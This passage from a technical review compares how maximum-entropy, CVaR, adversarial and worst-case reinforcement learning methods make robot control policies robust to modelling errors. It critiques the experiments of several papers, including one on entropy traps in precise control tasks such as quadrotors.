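The paper's main text lists TD3 as the baseline for the pushing and button tasks. Besides its lack of an entropy term, TD3 differs from SAC in that it learns a deterministic policy, adds noise only for exploration, and updates the policy less often than its value estimates. According to the appendix, however, the pushing baseline was the same SAC code with a tiny entropy coefficient, which isolates the effect of entropy much better. The coefficients for the button task suggest the same setup. The appendix describes no such control for the peg task, so other differences between the algorithms could explain part of that result.

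The blocks stood about halfway between the puck and the goal, and every episode began in the same state. A nearly deterministic policy therefore repeats almost the same push 100 times, so 100 collisions provide little more evidence than one. Eysenbach and Levine give the number of test episodes for these tasks but not the number of independently trained policies. They placed the blocks where a direct route would run into them. An adversary who knew how the MaxEnt policy usually moves the puck might have placed them where they would hurt its performance more.

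The button task changed only the observations, giving the policy a false position for the button while the real button stayed where it was. The task therefore tests tolerance of a sensor error, although the paper presents it as a change in the dynamics.

The jumping-puck experiment gives the clearest evidence that the entropy coefficient matters. All the policies did well when the puck stayed put, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with the larger jumps. Eysenbach and Levine take this as support for their claim that a larger coefficient enlarges the uncertainty set. The result is useful to a designer whether or not that claim is true, but it doesn't fix the flaw in their argument for it.

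The peg task comes closest to a worst-case test. The search algorithm CMA-ES looked for the most harmful hole position for each policy separately. Both policies succeeded almost every time after small shifts, and neither succeeded after shifts of more than 2 cm. Two features of the test may favour the MaxEnt policy. An episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends once the peg is in the hole, so a policy that moves randomly can try many spots while a deterministic one keeps pushing at the same wrong place. Random actions also make the measured success rate noisy, which makes the worst position harder to find.

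An entropy bonus has a different effect from adding the same amount of noise everywhere. In Eysenbach and Levine's two-dimensional navigation task, the MaxEnt policy moved predictably past costly regions near the start and more randomly later on. When they added an L-shaped obstacle, the MaxEnt policy often found a way around it, whereas the ordinary policy always hit it. Adding independent noise let the ordinary policy get around the obstacle too, but also sent it into the costly regions.

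### Altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the reward theorem on four standard control tasks, with five training runs per method. They scored each policy on the theorem's worst-case reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − log π(a | s).

On the altered reward, MaxEnt RL scored well and ordinary RL did not, although both did well on the original reward. This was nearly inevitable, because the average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the score is the ordinary return plus an entropy bonus. That is almost exactly what the MaxEnt policy was trained to maximize. With continuous actions, the entropy of a precise policy can be very negative. An action with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers the score by 3.2 at every step, however good the action is. The experiment confirms that SAC optimizes its own objective, but it doesn't show that the policy would perform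 well if a real reward were wrong.

In a more realistic test, Husain and colleagues trained SAC on a corrupted reward and measured its return under the true reward over 1,000 episodes. In one task, where the policy has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, they added a random amount averaging 5 whenever the true reward was −5 or less. A state with a true reward of −5 therefore scored about 0 in training, while a better state with a true reward of −4 still scored −4. In the other task, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah received about 3 extra whenever its true reward was 0 or less, so standing still could score higher than running slowly.

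In both tasks, a moderate entropy bonus gave a higher true return than no bonus, but performance fell when the bonus was too large, at a temperature of 1 for the pendulum and 2.5 for the runner. Husain and colleagues do not say how many policies they trained at each temperature, which matters because deep RL results often vary a good deal between training runs.

The reward theorem doesn't explain the gain on the pendulum. The pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on its position and speed, so the corruption raised the reward of every action in a bad state by about the same amount. Correcting the corruption lowers all those rewards together, which the theorem's adversary cannot do at any temperature. A simpler explanation is that the bonus kept SAC exploring, which made it less likely to settle for states with inflated rewards. However, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*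 (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) finds that the bonus can mislead learning in tasks that need precise actions.

### State entropy and larger changes

A bonus for random actions may only make a policy vary slightly around its usual route. A state-entropy bonus rewards visiting many different places, which should help more when something blocks the whole route. Ashlag and colleagues compared the two bonuses with unregularized training, using 25 training runs per method and 200 test episodes per policy. For each bonus, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced performance in the nominal environment by less than 5%. A designer could apply the same rule because it doesn't require knowing how the environment will change.

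The agents learned to cross an empty 8 by 8 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. They could move forward or turn. The experimenters then changed the grid in three ways.

| Change after training | No bonus | Policy entropy | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall six cells long in a random column | Well below state entropy | Well below state entropy | Best |
| Seven single-cell obstacles in random places | Poor | Best by a small margin | Close behind |
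| Goal in a random cell | Worst | Better | Best |

State entropy also did best in a version of the puck-pushing task with three 3 cm blocks between the puck and the goal. As the state-entropy temperature rose, success with the blocks improved and then levelled off.

The experimenters chose which parts of the state counted towards the entropy bonus. They used the agent's position and direction in the grid, and the puck's horizontal coordinates in the pushing task. This choice helped the method because it rewarded the agent for spreading out in the same space where the walls and blocks would appear. It is less clear that visiting more positions would have helped if the error had been in friction or mass.

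The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had a policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it. To separate their effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for another 2 million steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its actions became considerably less random, but it did about as well in the altered environment as before. The policy-entropy bonus therefore seems to have helped mainly with training, though one test can't rule out a lasting effect from the first phase.

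The pushing results seem to conflict with those of Eysenbach and Levine, whose policy-entropy agent often got around a similar set of blocks. The blocks were in different places, but the difference in algorithms may matter more. Their algorithm, SAC, counts the entropy of future actions in a state's value, which encourages the agent to seek states with many good options. Ashlag and colleagues used PPO for the pushing task and A2C for the grid, and standard versions of both reward only the randomness of the current action. The state-entropy bonus, by contrast, is added to the reward, so the agent can plan for it, and part of the bonus's advantage could come from this planning.

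The gain also depends on how many runs go into each entropy estimate. The bonus for a visited state grows with the distance to its nearest neighbours among the states from the same group of runs. Ashlag and colleagues kept the batch at 32 runs and varied the group size, choosing the temperature separately for each size. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy, and with few runs per group it could do worse. Performance in the nominal environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested only there would not notice the loss of protection.

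### Robustness without random actions

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) tests whether an entropy bonus still helps once the policy stops acting randomly. The benefit would disappear if the bonus helped only by making the policy try different routes. The experimenters trained policies on a pendulum and the hopper at several temperatures, without external noise. In the tests, the policies always chose the most likely action, and the experimenters added uniform noise to it. Over 100 episodes per temperature, policies trained at higher temperatures violated the safety constraints less often but earned lower returns.

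The paper's explanation is that the bonus steers policies away from valuable states where many actions lead to unavoidable failure. Near a cliff edge, for example, a policy has to act precisely and so gives up entropy, whereas further away it can act randomly. The bonus therefore builds a safety margin into the route, and the margin remains when the policy stops randomizing. The test suits this explanation well because such a margin protects against noise in the actions, but the margin may not protect against an unexpected wall.

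Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an explanation in the network itself. They trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, the three-variable Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. For each system they trained ten policies at each of five entropy settings, one of them zero, and then added noise to the observations. They measured robustness by the relative increase in cost,

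(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise.

On the Lorenz system, more entropy generally meant a smaller increase. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the increase shrank as entropy rose to an intermediate setting, then grew again, especially at the highest setting. The measure can make a poor policy look better than it is, because a rise from 20 to 25 counts as half as large as a rise from 10 to 15.

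The entropy bonus in these experiments declined steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training. After that, all the policies optimized the same objective, so the theorems about regularized objectives cannot explain why the final policies differed. The early bonus must have led training towards different solutions.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the size of the network's weights followed the same pattern as its sensitivity to noise. They multiplied together the norms of the layers, which gives an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. This product fell as entropy rose on the Lorenz system, while on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it fell and then rose again. A smoother network would react less to small errors in its observations.

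They also measured the Fisher information, which captures how strongly the action probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The more robust policies tended to have fewer extreme values. This is weaker evidence because the actions in these experiments are normally distributed, so the relevant part of the Fisher information is inversely proportional to their variance. Doubling the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter even if the network's average action stays the same. Lower values may therefore mean only that the policy still acts more randomly.

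The link between small weights and robustness is a correlation, and observation noise is only one kind of model error. Training with a direct penalty on the weights and no entropy bonus would show whether smoothness alone is enough to produce robustness.

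## Comparisons with explicit adversarial training

Most of the experiments above compared CVaR or an entropy bonus with ordinary training. Such comparisons can show that these objectives help, but not that they can replace adversarial training, which takes more computation. To test whether they can, experimenters have to train some policies against an adversary as well and compare how well all the policies perform in a changed environment.

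### How the adversaries work

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method called RARL. It is based on the idea that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an additional force opposes the robot's motion. RARL therefore trains a second policy that pushes on the simulated robot, for instance on the hopper's foot, and earns the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between using TRPO to improve the robot's policy for some iterations with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the robot's policy fixed. The adversary keeps changing because the robot might otherwise learn to beat only one particular adversary.

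Pinto and colleagues motivate the method with CVaR over possible transition kernels, with the adversary's maximum force corresponding to α. This correspondence is loose, because limiting the force of each push doesn't limit how much more likely a trajectory becomes. A push can also take the robot into states it would never reach in the nominal simulator. That is an advantage over CVaR, which can't introduce new events, but it also means no formula converts a maximum force into a value of α.

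If the adversary is too strong, learning becomes unstable or the robot never succeeds. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary may learn faster than the robot's policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances. Later methods use stability conditions from robust control to prevent this, but they require more tuning and computation.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the adversary partial control of the robot's own actions. In their PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability m, as a sudden shove might. In their NR-MDP, the robot always executes a blend of the two actions,

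(1 − m) × agent's action + m × adversary's action,

which resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

PR-MDP is a rectangular robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the kernels (and rewards) the adversary can produce by choosing the action a fraction m of the time. The adversary's share of the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent picks, so the agent's best action is the one with the highest reward plus next-state value. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, and the adversary makes it more cautious only by lowering the values of states where one bad action does great harm. In the three-state example, G and B both lead back to the start, so the values don't favour caution and the policy chooses a₁ at every m below 1. The adversary can also choose only among the traveller's own actions. It can raise the probability of B from 0.4 to at most 0.6, but if the true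 p is 0.3, a₁ leads to B with probability 0.7.

In an NR-MDP, the optimal policy may have to randomize. Suppose that actions lie between −1 and 1, m is 0.5, and the reward is the distance moved in either direction. The adversary can cancel any fixed action by playing its opposite, which keeps the robot still. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. The kind of randomness that an entropy bonus rewards therefore protects the agent here, as long as the adversary can't see which action the agent picked before choosing its own.

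Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, do without a trained opponent. The agent acts in the nominal simulator, but the value update also computes the next state in a few altered simulators, such as ones with longer poles, and uses the worst:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ min over simulators of Q(s′, a′).

The minimum is taken separately at each step, so this adversary can in effect change the length of the pole while the robot is balancing it.

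### Entropy bonuses and action adversaries on altered masses

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* compares SAC with Tessler and colleagues' two methods and with DDPG, the ordinary algorithm those methods build on. Eysenbach and Levine ran SAC with a small and a large entropy coefficient on the benchmark tasks from the earlier paper, which include HalfCheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. After training, they changed the robot's mass and ran each final policy for 30 episodes, repeating the whole procedure with five random seeds. The paper plots reward against relative mass for each task but gives no numbers. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that MaxEnt RL with the large coefficient is "at least competitive, if not better".

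Five seeds can support only a rough conclusion. If two methods vary equally between training runs, their averages have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to pass the usual significance test. Running 30 episodes per policy measures each policy more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

A larger problem is that SAC and DDPG differ in much more than entropy. SAC is newer, and its networks in this experiment were wider. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine therefore tried three changes to the adversarial methods, one at a time: widening the networks to match SAC's, adding a second value network, and increasing the exploration noise. None of these made a significant difference overall, but on the hopper, one of the three tasks, PR-MDP with the wider networks became the best method at large masses.

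The second value network generally made results worse, probably because taking the lower of two estimates helps only the agent. It keeps the agent, which maximizes value, from choosing actions it has overrated, but makes the adversary, which minimizes value, more likely to choose actions whose harm it has overrated. Eysenbach and Levine also suspect that the change weakened the adversary. A fair version would probably give the adversary the higher estimate.

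The comparison tests each modification separately, so it doesn't show how SAC would perform when combined with an adversary. Varying only SAC's entropy coefficient between two values does isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine report that only relatively large coefficients gave robustness. This is good evidence that the bonus matters, but it doesn't show whether the bonus or the adversary protects better.

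The test used a fixed change of mass. Because mass is a single number, the lowest point on each curve is the worst case over the masses tested. The plots don't show how the policies would cope with an opponent that times its pushes, which is what the adversarial methods trained for. Still, Tessler and colleagues had presented robustness to altered mass as a strength of their methods, so it was reasonable to test them on it.

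It is also unclear how a designer should choose the coefficient. A designer who chooses the large one because it performs well on the altered masses has used the test to tune one of the methods being compared. Ashlag and colleagues avoided this by deciding in advance how much nominal return could be lost.

PR-MDP may also be a weak representative of adversarial training, so matching it is a less demanding test than matching the best explicit method. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that PR-MDP was "lacking in robustness" in some of its experiments, although that paper proposes a rival method.

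### Adding an adversary to a regularized agent

If an entropy bonus gave the same protection as adversarial training, adding an adversary to an entropy-regularized agent should help little. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) tested this by comparing SAC with and without adversarial training on a simulated task in which one arm had to pick up a block while a second arm interfered. Against a trained opponent, the adversarially trained agent succeeded about 50% of the time and plain SAC about 30%. The two did about equally well when the second arm moved at random. However, the adversarially trained agent had practised against the same opponent used in the test, so part of its lead may be due to familiarity.

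Mankowitz and colleagues provide broader evidence by comparing four versions of MPO, an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last one. The versions had a KL penalty, worst-case updates, both or neither. They trained each version five times on nine simulated tasks, then tested it with body dimensions or masses not used in training. Adding worst-case updates to the version with the KL penalty improved results in all nine tasks, and adding them without the penalty also helped. Among agents with worst-case updates, the KL penalty never reduced performance much and improved it considerably on the Cheetah task. The two forms of protection therefore seem to add to each other.

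The same was true for a simulated robotic hand that had to turn a cube to a given orientation. The smallest cube in the uncertainty set had a half-width of 2 cm, while the tests included cubes as small as 1.5 cm in half-width. The advantage of worst-case updates grew as the cubes got smaller.

These comparisons favour the worst-case agents in that they had information about the tests. In the pole-balancing task, the test poles were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 m long. The worst-case agent's uncertainty set contained poles of 1.9 and 2.1 m as well as the nominal 0.5 m pole, whereas the other agent had trained only on the nominal pole. When Mankowitz and colleagues used one of the longer poles as the nominal one, the agents performed about equally well. In the pendulum task, however, worst-case updates still gave a clear advantage when the nominal model was the middle one of the set.

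To separate the effect of the worst-case rule from that of the extra information, they also trained an agent on the same three simulators but averaged its errors over them (domain randomization). It did significantly worse than the worst-case agent on both tasks where they tried it. Using 100 simulators in the pendulum task improved it, but it still did not beat the worst-case agent with three. Tripling the ordinary agent's training did not help. The worst-case agent's advantage therefore comes at least partly from the minimum in its update, not only from more data or variety.

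The method's benefit depends on choosing the simulators well. When the longest training pole was 3.5 m, performance on the 2.0 to 2.3 m poles fell because the policy was trained to handle a pole much longer than any in the test. The policy still outperformed the ordinary agent. A milder rule, which averages the next-state values over the simulators, did better for small changes and worse for large ones.

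The regularizer in these experiments is a KL penalty towards a reference policy, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus only if that policy is uniform. Mankowitz and colleagues didn't tune the penalty for robustness. Their results show that a worst-case update adds protection to an agent regularized in the usual way, but not whether a much larger entropy bonus could have given the same protection.

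### Twice regularized methods and their robust twins

Derman and colleagues derived an exact penalty that computes the robust objective with a formula rather than approximating it, so the main thing to compare is speed. The table gives their timings for the penalty (middle column) and for a method that solves a minimization problem at every update (right column).

| Computation | Ordinary | Twice regularized | Robust |
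|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning, 5 by 5 grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| One Q-learning update, 10 by 10 grid | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One neural-network update, pole balancing | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

The gap is smaller with neural networks. An update with the penalty takes about three times as long as an ordinary one, and an update with the robust method takes nine times as long as one with the penalty. These figures overstate how much time robustness itself requires. For these uncertainty sets, the formula solves the minimization problem, so anyone training a robust agent could use it and save the same time.

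Derman and colleagues also changed the environments after training. In the 10 by 10 grid, where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, they made it move in a random direction more and more often. The twice regularized and robust policies lost less reward than the ordinary one. The neural-network versions gave similar results on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountaincar). The twice regularized and robust agents usually tolerated changes better than the ordinary one, including sudden changes at the 20th step of an episode. When the researchers varied the pole's mass in Cartpole, all three did equally well. When they varied gravity in Mountaincar, the twice regularized agent did much better than the robust one.

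That last result is suspicious, because two methods with the same objective and uncertainty set should find equally robust policies. Judging by the formula for the penalty, something else probably caused it. These experiments used the same radii for every state and action, so the penalty ρᵣ + γ ρₚ ‖v‖ is the same at every step, whatever the agent does. In Cartpole, the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps the pole up. Subtracting a small constant makes each step worth slightly less, but keeping the pole up for as long as possible is still best. In the other two tasks, the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, so a constant penalty only increases the loss per step, and the fastest route is still best.

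In all three tasks, then, a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective is also optimal for the exact robust objective. The measured differences in robustness must come from the penalty's effect on learning, perhaps through a change in the scale of the values the network had to fit. The experiments support the claim about speed, but they provide little evidence of how much protection the worst-case objective provides. Testing the objective itself would require larger radii where the designer trusts the simulator less, so that the penalty could make some routes less attractive than others.

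### Generating bad trajectories from CVaR

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) starts from CVaR and ends up with something close to an adversary. It trains a diffusion model on ten-step trajectories from the simulator. The model generates new trajectories by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. A second network predicts the return of each trajectory, and at every denoising step the algorithm uses the gradient of this prediction to shift the states towards a lower return. A standard policy-gradient method then trains the policy on the resulting trajectories, and the new policy collects fresh data for the next round.

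EPOpt had to simulate many runs and discard most of them to obtain the worst tenth, whereas this method, called AD-RRL, generates bad runs directly. It also avoids one limit of CVaR in a deterministic simulator, because the diffusion model assigns some probability to trajectories close to those in its training data. The adversary can therefore produce transitions that the simulator would not.

Foffano and colleagues choose the size of each shift to keep any trajectory from becoming more than 1/α times as likely, as the CVaR dual requires. They give each denoising step i a limit ηᵢ, and these limits multiply to 1/α. But their proof establishes the limit only at the centre of the shifted distribution. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and the ratio of the shifted density to the original keeps growing beyond the new centre, so it exceeds ηᵢ for about half of the draws.

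The rule does limit the KL divergence of the generated trajectories from the model's ordinary ones. Each shift adds at most log ηᵢ, so the total is at most log(1/α). The same limit defines EVaR, which was ten times as high as CVaR at the same α in the two-slip chain. The method may therefore be much more cautious than its α suggests.

The experiments compare AD-RRL with six other methods on five simulated tasks. PolyGRAD uses the same kind of diffusion-based training without the harmful shifts. M2TD3 trains against the worst physical parameters in a given range, CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, and DR-PPO trains PPO on randomized parameters. PPO and TRPO are ordinary baselines. The table gives the training time and the average return on three of the tasks, measured in the unaltered environment after 1.5 million steps.

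| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | 92 hours |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | 62 hours |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | 2 to 3.5 hours |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | 30 minutes |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | 30 minutes |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | 30 minutes |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 | 30 minutes |

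The diffusion methods ran on a data-centre GPU and the others on a laptop, so the difference in computation is even larger than the difference in hours.

When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most cases, although its returns fell under extreme changes. The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD on the hopper. The two methods share a base algorithm and earned almost the same nominal return, but PolyGRAD lost more when the physics changed. The most likely reason is that AD-RRL trains on harmful trajectories.

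The comparison with M2TD3 is much less informative. M2TD3's hopper earned only 362 under normal physics, which means it had hardly learned to hop, so its low scores under altered physics can't be used to judge worst-case training. Foffano and colleagues also ran the model-free methods for 3 million steps. On the walker, M2TD3 then matched AD-RRL's nominal return and did better when the physics changed. It used twice as much data as AD-RRL but probably much less computation.

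CPPO's results in this study give little support for CVaR. Its nominal returns are lower than PPO's on two of the three tasks in the table, and Foffano and colleagues describe plain PPO and TRPO as surprisingly stable under altered physics, which they attribute to well-tuned implementations. CPPO came from a different code base, so its results may be due more to the code than to the objective. The study has no maximum-entropy baseline. AD-RRL's training includes an entropy bonus, but its weight of 0.00001 is too small to matter much.

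### What each method adds to training

An entropy bonus is the simplest option because it needs no additional networks and has only one setting, its coefficient. Eysenbach and Levine note that many implementations adjust this coefficient automatically to keep the policy's entropy above a target, so a designer who wants robustness has to choose the target with that in mind.

| Method | Added to training | Settings to choose |
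|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Nothing | Temperature |
| CVaR constraint on PPO | An estimate of the tail | Level and threshold |
| Twice regularized | The norm of the values | Two radii |
| Worst-case updates | Extra simulator steps | The altered simulators |
| RARL | A second policy and its training runs | Force limit, points of attack, update schedule |
| PR-MDP, NR-MDP | A second policy | The adversary's share of control |
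| AD-RRL | A trajectory generator and a return predictor | α and the generator's design |

The methods also differ in how much the designer has to know. Worst-case updates need a list of plausible simulators and software that can step each one from any given state. RARL needs only a guess about where forces might act and how strong they might be. A temperature requires no knowledge of the likely errors, but it also gives the designer no way to use such knowledge.

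### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest comparison would train one base algorithm, such as SAC, with a small and a large entropy coefficient, each with and without an adversary. Mankowitz and colleagues come closest with their four versions of MPO.

The policies being compared should also earn similar returns without any disturbance. A policy that is better overall will usually do better in altered environments too, which doesn't show that it is more robust. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and found that, even without disturbance, RARL earned more on average than plain TRPO on four of five tasks. Tessler and colleagues report a similar gain. One remedy is to set the temperature, α or force limit by a common rule, such as the cap on lost nominal return that Ashlag and colleagues used. Each method should then get the same tuning effort and the same information about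 the likely errors.

Finally, the evaluation has to include a search for the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) did this by freezing each trained policy and training a new adversary against it, repeating the process with ten random seeds. RARL held up fairly well against random noise in its actions, but the paper's own method, which trains against a group of adversaries, did better than RARL against the new adversaries, a difference that a test with only random disturbances could have missed.

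Even this search gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a stronger adversary might do more damage. The limit is loosest for policies that act randomly, because noisy returns make harmful disturbances harder to find, as in the peg task. Experimenters should therefore keep training the adversaries until the returns stop falling.

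## Precise control tasks and real robots

The simulated tasks in which an entropy bonus helped mostly allowed several solutions. A puck can pass a block on either side, and a peg can miss its hole a few times and still go in. But a quadrotor that has started to tip can recover only with a small range of rotor speeds. Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied soft-robust MDPs) show in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the MaxEnt objective can rank failure above success on such tasks.

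### Why a hopeless state can look attractive

The smallest example has two decisions, and each action is a number from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a narrow state, and a positive one leads to a broad state. In the narrow state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the broad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the narrow state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

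A policy that spreads its actions evenly over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative for narrow intervals. With temperature λ, the two states are therefore worth almost exactly

narrow: 1 + λ log 0.2,  broad: −1 + λ log 2.

The usable interval is ten times wider in the broad state, which gives that state an entropy advantage of λ log 10, or 2.30λ. This outweighs the difference in reward once λ exceeds 0.87. At λ = 1, as in the example, the narrow state has a value of −0.61 and the broad one −0.31.

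The exact MaxEnt policy still goes to the narrow state 43% of the time, because the two values are close. SAC did worse, centring its first action in the wrong half of the range. It represents a policy as a bell curve, which has less entropy than an even spread when confined to a narrow interval. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the narrow state.

The entropy bonus rewards states where many actions have similar value, whether those actions are all good or all bad. A state the agent cannot recover from therefore also earns the full bonus, because no action there changes the outcome. *Viability of Future Actions* credited the same preference with keeping policies away from cliff edges. The preference helps when there is another route, but it is harmful when the only route runs along the edge.

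At λ = 0.2, the temperature in the paper's main experiments, the broad state would need a reward above 0.54 to attract the policy. But the entropy advantage adds up across controls and over time. If a quadrotor has to keep each of four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range, acting at random in a hopeless state gives an entropy bonus 4 × 0.2 × log 10 = 1.84 higher than precise control does at every step of the episode.

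### Adding a trap to any problem

Zhang and colleagues turn the example into a general construction, the entropic bifurcation extension. Take any MDP with continuous actions and choose a state s. Between s and each possible next state s′, insert a new state with its own range of actions. Actions in an interval of width w₁ lead on to s′, and actions in another interval, of width w₂, end the run with some final reward. The MaxEnt value of the new state is

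λ log[ w₁ exp(Q₁/λ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/λ) ],

where Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ the value of ending. By adjusting the widths and the final reward, whoever builds the trap can set this to any number, and so control how good each next state looks from s. Ordinary training ignores the widths and takes the larger of Q₁ and Q₂. Its optimal policy therefore doesn't change, provided that ending never pays more than continuing and a small extra reward makes up for the discounting of the added step.

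Theorem 5.5 states that such a trap can make the MaxEnt policy at s follow any distribution over actions. With traps at every state, the MaxEnt policy's return can fall to that of the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem is slightly too strong as stated, because two actions that earn the same reward and lead to the same next state also lead to the same trap, so no trap can make the policy favour one of them. More importantly, the theorem shows only that such traps can exist, and experiments would have to show how often control tasks contain them.

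### Quadrotors, fast vehicles and the temperature

The main experiments compare SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In the quadrotor task, the aircraft must follow a straight path after a small disturbance. SAC quickly learned the simplified version, in which the policy sets only the thrust and the pitching force. In the realistic version, the policy sets all four rotor speeds, and SAC always failed while PPO succeeded. Zhang and colleagues trained new policies for each version, so the result is about learning, not transfer from a simple model to a realistic one. The realistic version also has twice as many controls, which makes it harder in general and increases the entropy available in hopeless states.

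PPO also did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curve and at controlling a small quadruped with eight joints. SAC did better on the hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting around a wall. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal was rewarded at first.

The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for the MaxEnt methods. The paper shows PPO's returns only as learning curves.

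| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Adjusting the temperature automatically raised the average return on the vehicle task and lowered it on the other two. SAC with this adjustment never beat PPO on the tasks where plain SAC had failed. The same temperature applies to every state, so lowering it enough for the critical moments would also remove the entropy bonus everywhere else.

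SAC-AdaEnt adjusts the bonus state by state. It trains one value network that counts future entropy and one that doesn't, and compares their values for a sample of actions. Where the values differ strongly, the policy update uses those without future entropy but keeps the bonus for the current action. The improvement on both difficult tasks therefore suggests that SAC did poorly because its values favored actions leading to high-entropy states. If each mean comes from five runs, the gain over SAC is about two standard errors for the quadrotor and one and a half for the vehicle. Soft Q-learning, another MaxEnt method, also improved on both tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues present AdaEnt as a diagnostic rather than a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values reliably is unrealistic when there are many controls.

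Standard PPO with an entropy bonus would probably avoid this trap because the bonus does not account for future entropy. The experiments don't show whether a fixed temperature well below 0.2 would have been enough for SAC to avoid it too.

None of these tests changed the environment after training, so they don't measure robustness, but they do show that the bonus can prevent a policy from learning the task at all.

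### Planning on top of a MaxEnt policy

Planning at run time can restore some of the precision that a random policy lacks. *Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) combines planning with such a policy in a method called MELRO. In the unaltered simulator, MELRO trains a MaxEnt policy, a model that predicts the next state and a network that estimates later rewards. On the running robot, the policy proposes a mean and a spread for each of the next few actions. The planner tries random variations, predicts their rewards with the learned model, adds an entropy bonus to the score and moves towards the better ones. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the robot's new state.

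Bok and colleagues tested MELRO on standard simulated walking and running tasks. They changed the lengths of the torso and legs, changed the damping of the joints, and disabled joints one at a time. They compared a policy trained without entropy and a MaxEnt policy, each with and without planning. Averaged over all the changes, the MaxEnt policy beat the plain one, planning improved both, and MELRO did best.

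Planning also improved the MaxEnt policy more than the plain one. One likely reason is that random actions gave the model more varied training data, and its predictions were more accurate on the altered robots. That benefit comes from exploration during training, so it would remain if the robot acted predictably afterwards. However, only one of the two planners includes an entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of better data alone.

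Some failures don't show up in the averages. When the simulated cheetah lost the use of its back hip, the MaxEnt policy without planning got stuck at the start of every episode. With the back knee or front ankle disabled, both the MaxEnt policy and MELRO did slightly worse than the plain policy. Bok and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can hurt performance when a task needs precise control or when the robot has changed only a little.

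They also tuned the planner's settings separately for each change. A designer who doesn't know what will go wrong can't do that, and the policies without planning had no such advantage. The comparison with domain randomization is more even, because the domain-randomized policies trained on the same range of changes used in the tests. Those policies did better on altered lengths and damping, and MELRO did better on disabled joints.

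In one test, a real Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research, had to move its hand to a random point. Over 20 runs, the hand ended 11.7% closer on average with MELRO than with the MaxEnt policy alone. Planning without an entropy bonus gave a clear improvement, and adding the bonus reduced the distance further. Each decision with MELRO took about 0.105 seconds on part of a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for the policy alone.

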